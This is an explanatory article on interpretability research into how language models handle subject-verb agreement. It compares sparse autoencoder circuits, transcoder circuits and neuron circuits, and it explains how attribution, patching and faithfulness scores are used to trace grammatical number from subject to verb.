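# Transcoder circuits and attribution graphs for grammatical agreement in language models

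## Grammatical agreement and the parts of a language model that handle it

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. Linguists call this agreement, when a property of one word determines the form of another. English present-tense verbs agree in number with their subjects, regardless of the number of any other noun in the sentence. Here the noun closest to the verb, "cabinet", is singular. A noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number is called an attractor, because speakers sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake.

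A language model generates text by predicting one word after another, and it faces the same problem when its prompt ends at "The keys to the cabinet". It should give "are" a higher probability than "is". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) divide the task into three steps. The model has to detect the subject's number, carry that information to the prediction position (the last word of the prompt, where the model produces the next one), and favour the matching verb form. The internal components that do this form an agreement circuit, and researchers disagree about which components to build it from.

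### Why researchers test models on agreement

Agreement matters to linguists because it depends on sentence structure rather than word order. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so a model that uses only a fixed window of recent words will sometimes miss the subject. The shortcut "agree with the most recent noun" fails whenever that noun is an attractor. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used these properties to test LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded today's models. They trained a small network on Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural, and it erred in 0.83% of cases. But a network given only the common nouns erred in only 4.2%, so most sentences require little grammar. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error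 rate rose to about 6%, and with four attractors it reached 17.6%.

Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. A Google language model with over a billion parameters chose the wrong verb form in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not a sufficient training signal for agreement. Results from later models contradict that conclusion, at least for simple constructions. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1b, an open 16-layer model trained without grammatical supervision, picks the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject in 94.8% of their test pairs. Its errors all involve attractors. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that current models in general still do worse when an attractor intervenes.

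Agreement is also a practical subject for researchers who study model internals. The correct rule is short and known in advance, and a template can generate hundreds of sentences. Researchers can also easily construct minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Every difference between the model's internal states on these two prompts results from changing "key" to "keys".

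Some evidence suggests that findings about subject–verb agreement bear on other kinds of agreement too. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, examined seven open models and identified, for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, the 1% of units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Subject–verb agreement, determiner–noun agreement ("these keys") and the agreement of words like "themselves" shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, compared with 6% to 8% with phenomena unrelated to agreement. The causal evidence is less consistent, as switching off a phenomenon's units lowered accuracy by an average of 20.9 points in one model and 0.8 in another.

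### How number travels from subject to verb

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The keys to the cabinet" makes five. The model turns each token into a vector, and from then on it maintains one running vector for each position, called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), and both add their output to the stream:

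new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream therefore does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: a layer writes a vector into it, and any later layer can read that vector out. (Before reading, a layer also rescales the stream, a step called normalisation.)

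An MLP block works on one position at a time. At "keys" it can process whatever the stream holds there, but it has no access to "cabinet". Only attention moves information between positions, so the number of the subject has to pass through at least one attention head to reach the verb. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that shows this in two-layer transformers with one head per layer, trained on artificial agreement sentences. In three training runs, blocking the attention link from the subject to the verb position in one layer reduced accuracy to about 0.50, which is chance. In a fourth run, blocking that link was not enough to reduce accuracy to chance, because part of the information passed through the other layer.

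An attention head has two separable parts. The query–key part, or QK, determines which position to read from. It compares the stream at the current position with the stream at each earlier one and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, the attention pattern. The output–value part, or OV, determines what to copy from there. If x_j is the stream at position j and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, the head adds to position i the vector

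Σ_j A_ij · W_OV · x_j

where W_OV is a matrix that training has fixed. For agreement, QK has to give "keys" a high weight when the model is at "cabinet", and OV has to carry plurality across. Elhage and colleagues reported seeing heads of roughly this sort, which copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words and so help the model conjugate verbs.

The separation affects every method of tracing circuits. If a researcher records the attention pattern on one prompt and holds it constant, the head becomes a linear map, and its effects are easy to add up. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that a trace made this way can show that information came from "keys", but not why the head attended to "keys" rather than "cabinet". When the sentence contains an attractor, that choice is a large part of what researchers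 want to explain.

Much of the remaining computation happens in the MLP blocks, which are made up of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries at its position and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies its own fixed output vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons in each layer and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by another matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The usual measure of agreement is the logit difference, which is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. It is positive when the model gets the verb right.

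### Neurons and features

Most researchers came to think that a single neuron rarely stands for a single concept, such as "plural subject" or "start of a prepositional phrase". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several unrelated kinds of input, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons. The residual stream is even more crowded. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer transformer, where by the halfway point about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, so the vectors they write cannot all be orthogonal.

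A sparse dictionary is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a large set of directions, called features, chosen so that a few of them suffice to describe any one activation. The most common type is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition of an activation x as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) · v_i + b + ε(x)

Here v_i is the direction of feature i (its decoder vector), f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. An encoder vector for each feature computes f_i from x. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total feature activity, which pushes most f_i to zero. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as x has dimensions.

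The training objective does not tie features to meanings, so a person has to check whether a feature corresponds to "plural noun" by looking at the text on which it is active. In these dictionaries, the error ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in x, so a circuit that includes error terms as nodes is partly unexplained.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads or neurons and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on the model while it runs.

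One intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the task. Using zero is arbitrary, since later layers may rely on the component's usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues therefore used the component's average over a reference set of prompts, as does most work on agreement circuits. This method, called mean ablation, removes only the information that varies across the set. If half the reference prompts have singular subjects and half have plural ones, it removes the subject's number but keeps the information that a noun is present.

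The other intervention is patching, which replaces the activation with its value on a different prompt, usually the other member of a minimal pair. The effect of patching component a is

effect = m(clean prompt, with a set to its value on the partner prompt) − m(clean prompt)

where m is the logit difference or some similar measure.

Mean ablation and patching had different effects on one attention head in layer 13 of pythia-1b. Yao and colleagues measured the model's preference for the correct verb as a difference in log-probabilities, which on a single prompt equals the logit difference. The average over their test sentences was 3.48. Mean-ablating the head reduced it to 1.15, so the model still preferred the correct verb, but much less strongly. Patching in the head's output from the partner sentence reduced it to −1.25, so the model preferred the wrong verb. The preference reversed because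 patching supplied evidence for the opposite grammatical number, whereas ablation removed most of the evidence about whether the subject was singular or plural.

### The faithfulness and completeness scores

Two scores summarise how well a circuit accounts for a behaviour. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. Write m(C) for the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit is ablated, m(M∖C) for the average when the circuit itself is ablated, and m(∅) for the average when every node is ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, following Marks and colleagues, define

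faithfulness score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness score = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the intact model has an average logit difference of 4.2, and ablating everything reduces it to 0.2. The circuit should account for the 4.0 between these values. If the circuit running alone gives 3.4, its faithfulness score is (3.4 − 0.2) / 4.0 = 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 0.8, the completeness score is (0.8 − 0.2) / 4.0 = 0.15. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1 and a completeness score of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

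Both scores are necessary because models contain redundant components. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. A researcher who found only one would measure perfect faithfulness, but the completeness score would reveal the omission because ablating that circuit would not change the model's performance. They observed similar redundancy in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. When they ablated all the heads that copied a name to the output in a name-completion task, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

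Their own completeness test is stricter than the score now common in work on agreement. It requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when any subset of the circuit is removed. They searched for subsets that fail this test and found some where the two differed by as much as 87% of the original logit difference. The usual score checks only the removal of the whole circuit at once, so a circuit can pass and still misrepresent how its parts work together.

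Faithfulness scores also depend on how the ablation was done. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices an experimenter has to make, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. The seven earlier studies they surveyed each used a different combination, and seemingly minor changes often altered the same circuit's score considerably. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the procedures match.

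### What an agreement circuit should consist of

Researchers have proposed three main kinds of node for an agreement circuit. Marks and colleagues used autoencoder features, which describe what an activation contains. Others use the features of a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so the features replace the layer's computation instead of describing its result. Arora and colleagues returned to the model's own neurons and argue that these yield circuits just as small. Supporters of these units disagree about whether a circuit's connections are the same on every input. Part of the link between two transcoder features comes from weights alone and never changes, so it could help describe agreement in general and not just in one sentence. But the link from subject to verb also runs through attention, and attention patterns vary with the prompt.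 Supporters also disagree about whether the circuit reflects the model's own computation. A dictionary is a separately trained approximation, and it could arrive at "are" by steps that the original model does not take. Neurons avoid that objection, but researchers still have to work out what they mean.

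## Circuits built from sparse autoencoders

The main argument for building agreement circuits from sparse autoencoders is that they leave the model intact. An autoencoder's features and error term add up to exactly the original activation, so a researcher can write the sum back into the model without changing its output. The researcher can then change or remove each feature, or take a gradient through it, like any other variable in the model's computation. This works for any vector the model produces, including the outputs of attention blocks.

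Marks and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons in Pythia-70M. The workers found features significantly more interpretable, especially those that took part in a circuit. Interpretable circuits have practical uses. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then inspected the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy on gender-balanced biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. They gave up on the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret hardly any of them.

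### The agreement benchmark

Marks and colleagues built agreement circuits for two models. For Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, they trained 19 sparse autoencoders: one for the embeddings (the initial token vectors) and three for each layer, covering its attention output, MLP output and residual stream. For Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each. The test sentences follow four templates.

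| Construction | Example prompt | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

Every prompt has a partner that differs only in the number of the noun governing the verb. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" is paired with "The secretary near the cars", so in the two "across" templates only one prompt in each pair contains an attractor. In the "within" template, the governing noun comes directly before the verb, and the competing noun comes earlier.

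### Scoring nodes and edges with gradients

The 19 dictionaries for Pythia-70M contain over 600,000 features. Patching each of them separately, at every position and for every pair of prompts, would take far too many runs of the model. Marks and colleagues estimate the effects instead. Let m be the log-probability of the verb form that fits the partner prompt minus that of the form that fits the original. If feature a has the value a_clean on the original prompt and a_patch on the partner, then

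estimated effect of a = (∂m/∂a) · (a_patch − a_clean)

If a plural-noun feature has the value 0 at "teacher" and 3 at "teachers", and m rises by 0.4 for each unit of the feature, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all features at once.

The estimate extends a straight line from the original prompt, so it is inaccurate if the slope changes between 0 and 3. Marks and colleagues found that it was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients, which average the slope over ten points between the two values. They then averaged the scores over all pairs for a template and kept nodes above a threshold. The same feature at two different positions counts as two nodes.

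Integrated gradients take considerably more compute than plain gradients. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction that takes less, treating attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each activation function as constants during the backward pass. On agreement in Pythia-70M, it produced circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients. On a different task, in which prompts call for one of two names, plain gradient estimates for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of real patching, compared with 0.956 for the corrected estimates.

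For an edge from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d, Marks and colleagues multiply three quantities:

edge score = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u_patch − u_clean)

The last factor is how much u differs between the two prompts. The middle factor converts this difference into a change in d, counting only the direct route from u to d and blocking routes through other nodes. The first factor converts the change in d into a change in the model's preference between the verb forms.

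### What the circuits contain

Circuits of about 100 feature nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B accounted for more than half of each model's performance on held-out sentences. Circuits built from neurons needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to reach half. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the models' performance on the task.

These figures favour the feature circuits in two ways. First, some of the nodes are error terms, and each of those stands for a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness score any circuit could reach, while removing only those of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Second, the researchers left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because features in the early layers respond to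 particular words and the held-out sentences use different words.

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to get circuits small enough to label by hand. For agreement across a relative clause, the resulting circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Both circuits had a faithfulness score of 0.21, so they explain about a fifth of the behaviour.

In both models, some features detect the subject's number at the subject itself and promote all verbs of the matching form. A second route starts from the same features but also uses features that respond to the word that opens a relative clause or prepositional phrase. At the last word of that clause or phrase, attention brings in the subject's number, and further features there favour one verb form. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the number of a noun phrase's main noun. They stay active until the phrase ends, except on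 any distracting phrase inside it that has the opposite number.

The circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share over 85% of their features in each model. Because the two constructions differ in grammar and in the words between subject and verb, this overlap is the best evidence in the study that the circuits capture something more general than a response to one template. The overlap with the simple and "within" templates is smaller. The 85% figure measures only shared features, and two circuits can connect the same features differently.

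### Why an edge through an MLP depends on the prompt

Take an edge from a feature u in the residual stream, just before an MLP layer, to a feature d in that layer's output. Increasing u by a small amount adds a little of its decoder vector v_u to the stream. Every neuron in the layer reads the stream through its own input weights w_k, so its input z_k changes in proportion to w_k · v_u. The neuron's activation changes by that amount multiplied by g′(z_k), the slope of the activation function g at the neuron's current input. The neuron then writes the change along its output vector o_k, and d picks it up through its encoder vector e_d. If d is active, and leaving normalisation aside, the effects of all the neurons add up to

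∂d/∂u = Σ_k (e_d · o_k) · g′(z_k) · (w_k · v_u)

The first and last factors in each term are fixed after training, but the slope between them changes with the prompt. The slope is close to 0 when the neuron's input is strongly negative and close to 1 when it is strongly positive, and that input depends on everything in the residual stream at that position. Pythia-70M has 2,048 neurons in each layer, so each edge of this kind depends on 2,048 slopes.

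Suppose the plural-noun feature u connects to d through two neurons, whose fixed factors multiply to +0.6 for the first and −0.5 for the second. On a prompt where the slopes are 1 and 0, the connection from u to d is +0.6. On another prompt the slopes are 0.2 and 1, and the connection is 0.12 − 0.5 = −0.38. Because u promotes d on the first prompt and suppresses it on the second, the average connection of 0.11 doesn't accurately describe either prompt.

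Marks and colleagues calculate their slopes at each original prompt's activations and average the edge scores over the template. An edge in their diagrams therefore summarizes what happened on those sentences and may not hold for a new one. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP layer, including its neurons, so the connections between features no longer depend on these slopes.

### Full interventions in place of gradients

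Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, also use autoencoders on Pythia-70M but object to ranking features by gradient. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas a feature that marks plural nouns is either absent or present at full strength. They found that in a nonlinear model, the gradient predicts the effect of adding or removing such a feature less well than one might expect.

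Their main example concerns three features of the first MLP layer that make the model choose a plural verb when activated on a singular noun. In sentences like "The man in the park", all three were among the 60 candidates with the largest gradients. When the noun was inside a relative clause ("The man that the dog"), the search returned only one of them, although patching at full strength showed that the other two had strong effects there too. Marks and colleagues had already found plain gradients unreliable in the first MLP layer, so the example is stronger evidence against the plain gradient than against the integrated version.

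Solinsky and Pakhomov measure an edge by replacing u with its value from the partner sentence and recording how far d moves towards its own value there:

strength = (d after the replacement − d before) / (d in the partner sentence − d before)

Giving the main plural-noun feature its singular value in plural sentences moved the main plural-verb feature 75% of the way to its singular level. The same method measures the effect on the verb, using 367 verb pairs. A single pair such as "is" and "are" would also pick up tense features, since both words introduce forms like "is running". A full intervention measures an edge more accurately than a gradient does, but the result still depends on the sentences used.

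Patching can also mislead by showing an effect that a feature can have but that the model does not use. One MLP feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers patched it at the end of a relative clause. In unpatched runs, its activity there followed the number of the noun inside the clause, not that of the main subject. The researchers therefore also require that a feature's unpatched values differ between singular and plural sentences.

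Solinsky and Pakhomov still used gradients to narrow down the candidates in Pythia-70M before patching. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, this screening missed important features, so they had to test every feature in the embedding dictionaries by intervention. The method therefore requires a lot of compute for large models.

### Plural as the marked form

Nearly all the noun-number features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M are active on plural nouns and weak or absent on singular ones. Features that are more active on singular nouns appeared only in a set of longer sentences they had generated with ChatGPT and edited by hand. They conclude that the model uses a privative code, in which a feature marks the plural and its absence means the default, singular. The model's handling of verbs fits this account, since it favours singular verbs by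 default and a plural subject works mainly by suppressing that preference.

Interventions support the same conclusion in two of the three models. In Pythia-70M, on sentences with a relative clause, removing the strongest plural feature from the embeddings of plural subjects moved the verb preference 64% of the way to singular, while adding it to singular subjects moved the preference only 21% of the way to plural. The figures for Gemma-2-2b were 56% and 26%. In Llama-3.1-8b, adding the feature had the larger effect, at 69% compared with 46% for removing it. All three models still seem to encode number mainly with plural features, since a search of their embeddings found only one feature that was more active on singular nouns. But the researchers examined only the embeddings in the two larger models, so they did not test the rest of the Pythia-70M circuit there.

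The Pythia-70M features also overlap. Eight embedding features passed the threshold on the relative-clause sentences, and their separate effects add up to 360% of the distance from plural to singular, whereas independent contributions would total about 100%. Some divide plural nouns by meaning, with one strongest on words for people and another on inanimate objects. Others behaved almost identically, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders had split single features into several, which makes the circuit look more complicated than it is.

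Good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has found the model's real units. Their autoencoders captured 80% to 90% of the variance in most of Pythia-70M's activations, but about as much in an untrained copy of the model. The evidence that these features matter for agreement therefore has to come from the interventions.

### Features on attention outputs

One feature in the output of Pythia-70M's fifth attention block promotes plural verbs only when other words separate the verb from its subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced two routes by which attention carries grammatical number from the subject to the last word of such sentences. One is direct, and the other passes through the word right after the subject, such as "that", where a feature for singular subjects competes with one for plural subjects. From there, number reaches the last word through the fifth-block feature. Even in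 sentences of 11 tokens, they found no other word that relayed it.

This feature also explains some of the model's mistakes. After a plural subject, it is active on every word of the relative clause, including the point where the model must predict the clause's own verb. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the feature favours a plural verb. Removing the feature there shifted the model towards singular verbs and eliminated much of the interference.

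A circuit of transcoder features has no node for a finding like this, because transcoders provide features only for MLP layers. Attention appears only as a link between features at different positions. Researchers can also test autoencoder circuits by ablation in the original model. When Marks and colleagues mean-ablate every node outside a circuit, the rest of the network runs on its own weights. A transcoder replaces some of those weights, so researchers who ablate its features in the replacement model still have to show that the original model would respond the same way.

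Features on attention outputs describe the information a head moved, but not why the head attended to the subject. To find out, Solinsky and Pakhomov trained an autoencoder on the query and key vectors of each head, from which the model computes the head's attention pattern. They examined a head that carried 56% of the link between the main plural-noun and plural-verb features, and removed the autoencoder's 1,024 features from its query vector one at a time. About 11.0% of the removals weakened the link by more than half, compared with 11.6% when they removed random directions, and they abandoned the attempt.

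## Transcoders and fixed weights between features

The connections between autoencoder features vary with the prompt, so a circuit traced on one sentence does not show what else might activate a feature in another. Averaging over many sentences hides how much a connection mattered in any one of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed transcoders mainly to deal with this problem. When a transcoder replaces an MLP layer, the connection between two features has one part that depends on the prompt and another that researchers can compute from the weights alone.

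### What a transcoder learns

A transcoder is a small network with one hidden layer, and the units of that layer are its features. When the vector x enters the MLP layer, feature i has the activation

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

Here e_i is the feature's encoder vector, c_i is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The transcoder's output adds up the decoder vectors v_i in proportion to these activations:

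T(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) · v_i + b

Training adjusts the vectors and constants to minimise

loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the layer's true output and the transcoder's prediction. The second penalises feature activations so that only a few features are active on any token, and λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Dunefsky and colleagues gave each transcoder 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. For GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, this gives 24,576 features per layer.

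A basic sparse autoencoder has the same encoder, decoder and penalty, but it has to reproduce its own input. If S(y) is the autoencoder's output for an MLP output y, its loss is

loss = ‖y − S(y)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(y)

The autoencoder doesn't use the MLP's input x, so its weights don't describe how the layer turns x into y. A transcoder is trained to predict y from x, so its encoder vectors describe conditions in the layer's input, and its decoder vectors describe what the layer outputs when those conditions hold.

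Each neuron in a model like GPT-2 also has an input vector and an output vector, so neurons have the same kind of fixed connections between them. The case for transcoders depends on their features being easier to interpret than neurons, and on fewer of them being active at a time.

### The connection between two features at one position

The derivation relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Take an earlier feature u and a later feature d at the same position. If d is active, ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and its activation is e_d · x′ + c_d, where x′ is the vector entering d's layer. Normalisation aside, x′ is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP blocks. The dot product with e_d therefore splits into one contribution from each block. For the MLP layer that u belongs to, the contribution is

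e_d · MLP(x) ≈ e_d · T(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) · (v_i · e_d) + e_d · b

The approximation is only as good as the transcoder. One term of the sum belongs to u:

contribution of u to d = f_u(x) · (v_u · e_d)

The first factor is the activation of u, which varies with the prompt. The second is the dot product of u's decoder vector with d's encoder vector, which is the same on every prompt. The formula does not include the slopes of individual neurons, which made the connections between autoencoder features vary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this factorisation among its formal results.

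Normalisation complicates this, because its scaling factor depends on everything in the stream at that position. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate the factor by comparing the vector's length before and after normalisation, and treat it as a constant. Strictly, the contribution therefore has a third factor that varies with the prompt, but all contributions to d at a given position share it, so it cannot change their signs or their order of size.

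In this example with invented numbers, two early-layer features, "plural noun" and "person noun", feed a later feature, "plural human subject". The table compares the last word of two prompts, with all other contributions left out and the normalisation factor set to 1.

| Quantity | "The teachers" | "The keys" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "plural noun" | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Fixed weight from "plural noun" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
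| Contribution of "plural noun" | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Activation of "person noun" | 3.0 | 0 |
| Fixed weight from "person noun" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Contribution of "person noun" | 1.2 | 0 |
| Constant of the later feature | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Activation of "plural human subject" | 0.6 | 0 |

On "The teachers", the contributions total 2.4, which exceeds the threshold of 1.8, so the later feature has an activation of 0.6. On "The keys", the total is 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the later feature stays inactive even though "plural noun" contributes more than it does on "The teachers". The fixed weight of 0.6 shows how strongly and in which direction "plural noun" influences the later feature, but not whether the later feature will be active.

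Longer paths depend on the prompt in the same way. If u affects d through an intermediate feature m, the contribution along that path is

f_u(x) · (v_u · e_m) · (v_m · e_d)

and this holds only on prompts where m is active. The model's nonlinearity has not disappeared. It now lies in which features are active, and since only a few are active at once, a researcher can list them.

### Connections between different positions

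In "The keys to the cabinet", let u be a feature at position s, on "keys", and d a later feature at position t, on "cabinet". The connection now runs through an attention head in a layer between them. With the head's matrix W_OV and its attention weight A_ts, the formula becomes

contribution of u at s to d at t = A_ts · f_u(x_s) · (e_d · W_OV · v_u)

where x_s is the input to u's layer at position s.

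| Factor | Position of the two features | Changes with the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| f_u, activation of the earlier feature | same or different | yes |
| Normalisation factors | same or different | yes |
| v_u · e_d | same | no |
| A_ts, attention weight | different | yes |
| e_d · W_OV · v_u | different | no |

Each head has its own W_OV, so a pair of features has a separate fixed weight for every head between them. One head might carry plurality from u to d while another suppresses it. The balance depends on how strongly each head attends to "keys" on a particular prompt, so the fixed weights alone cannot predict how strong the subject-to-verb link will be in a new sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights as given.

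To find a circuit, they start from one feature on one prompt and calculate how much each earlier feature, attention head and token embedding contributes to it. They keep the largest contributions, repeat the calculation for each of these, and discard all but the strongest paths at every step. Merging the surviving paths gives a graph in which each edge has a known fixed part and a known prompt-specific part.

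### Reading a feature without running text

Because encoder vectors are fixed, a researcher can calculate how much each word in the vocabulary would directly contribute to a feature. If W_E is the matrix whose columns are the token embeddings, the scores for feature i are

de-embedding of i = W_Eᵀ · e_i

This vector has one entry for each token. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames. For a plural-noun feature in the same layer, the highest-scoring tokens should be plural nouns.

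Features in later layers depend more on earlier features than on raw embeddings. To interpret a later feature, Dunefsky and colleagues find the first-layer features with the strongest fixed connections to it and read their de-embeddings. One seventh-layer feature had strong connections from the surname feature described above and from another whose top tokens included "Burnett" and "Hawkins". They concluded that the seventh-layer feature represents surnames in general.

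To test how much a researcher can learn this way, they carried out nine blind case studies on randomly chosen features in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small. The researcher had to work out what a feature responds to without seeing any text on which it was active. The researcher could use fixed weights freely and trace circuits on prompts with the words hidden. In seven of the studies, the researcher was also not allowed to know which first-layer features were active on a prompt, since those mostly stand for single tokens and would have revealed much of the text.

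The first study traced a feature on a prompt where it was strongly active, without the researchers reading the prompt's text. At the feature's position, the main contributions came from first-layer features whose de-embeddings were all variants of a semicolon. Attention brought in a feature for years from the token before, the surname feature from the token before that, and a feature for opening brackets from further back. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they looked at the text, the examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

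The researchers judged five of their nine guesses right, two mostly right and two wrong. One of the five correct guesses was that the feature was largely uninterpretable. One wrong guess was that a feature responded to biology as a field of study, when it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. The other was about a feature that depended heavily on attention from many earlier words. The researchers guessed that it responded to phrases like "with a total estimated", which fitted many of the strongest examples but not the weaker ones. They note that connections through attention were generally harder to interpret in these studies, which matters for agreement because the subject's number always arrives through attention.

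One of the mostly correct guesses was that a feature responds to past-tense synonyms of "catch". It responds only to forms of "caught", and mainly to the participle. Its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so the transcoders had lost much of the distinction between the participle and the simple past. The citation feature's activation also fell, from about 12 to about 5. Both tests replaced eight layers at once, so errors from one layer could add to those of the next.

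Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated how features are interpreted from weights. Their method, WeightLens, collects the tokens with unusually high de-embedding scores and adds the tokens already assigned to strongly connected earlier features. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature. This last step is needed because not every large fixed weight matters in practice. With 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, many pairs of unrelated features have dot products well away from zero, even if they are never active together.

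The method produced a validated description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the Gemma and Llama models, this share was lowest in the middle layers. The validated descriptions scored about as well as ones that a language model had written from examples of text that activated the features. Most of the remaining features depend on context, so no list of tokens describes them. The method should work well for a "plural noun" feature but poorly for a feature at "cabinet" that represents a plural subject earlier in the sentence, because the word "cabinet" alone should not activate the latter feature.

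### The greater-than circuit

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns most of the probability to two-digit endings above 37. As with agreement, an earlier word constrains a later one. Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour in 2023 and found that the MLP in layer 10 (counting from 0) is important to it. Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with transcoders.

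They began with a single prompt and found that the layer-10 features received the year through one attention head in layer 9. They then ran all 100 prompts of this form and selected the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. For each selected feature d, they computed the fixed weight e_d · W_OV · v_u from every first-layer feature u through that head. The de-embeddings of the most strongly connected first-layer features had two-digit numbers near the top. The clarity of this result surprised the researchers, since only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. In this case, they could identify the right information from the fixed weights through a head, without using the attention pattern.

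Each of the three most variable features responds to a range of years and raises the scores of the years that follow it. This suggests a simple account of the layer, in which a few features each cover part of the century. Dunefsky and colleagues did not study agreement, but in a model that computed it this way, one feature would respond to plural subjects and raise the scores of plural verbs.

They also tested whether transcoder features describe the layer more compactly than its neurons do. They ranked features and neurons by how much their activations varied over the 100 prompts, and set all but the top few to zero. They measured performance as the total probability of later years minus that of all other years. Keeping fewer than 24 features preserved more of the model's performance than keeping the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop because it raised the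 scores of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer's performance.

The comparison probably favours the features, because setting a unit to zero is a mild change for a transcoder feature, which is inactive on most inputs. Neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so mean ablation would have been a fairer test of them.

### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

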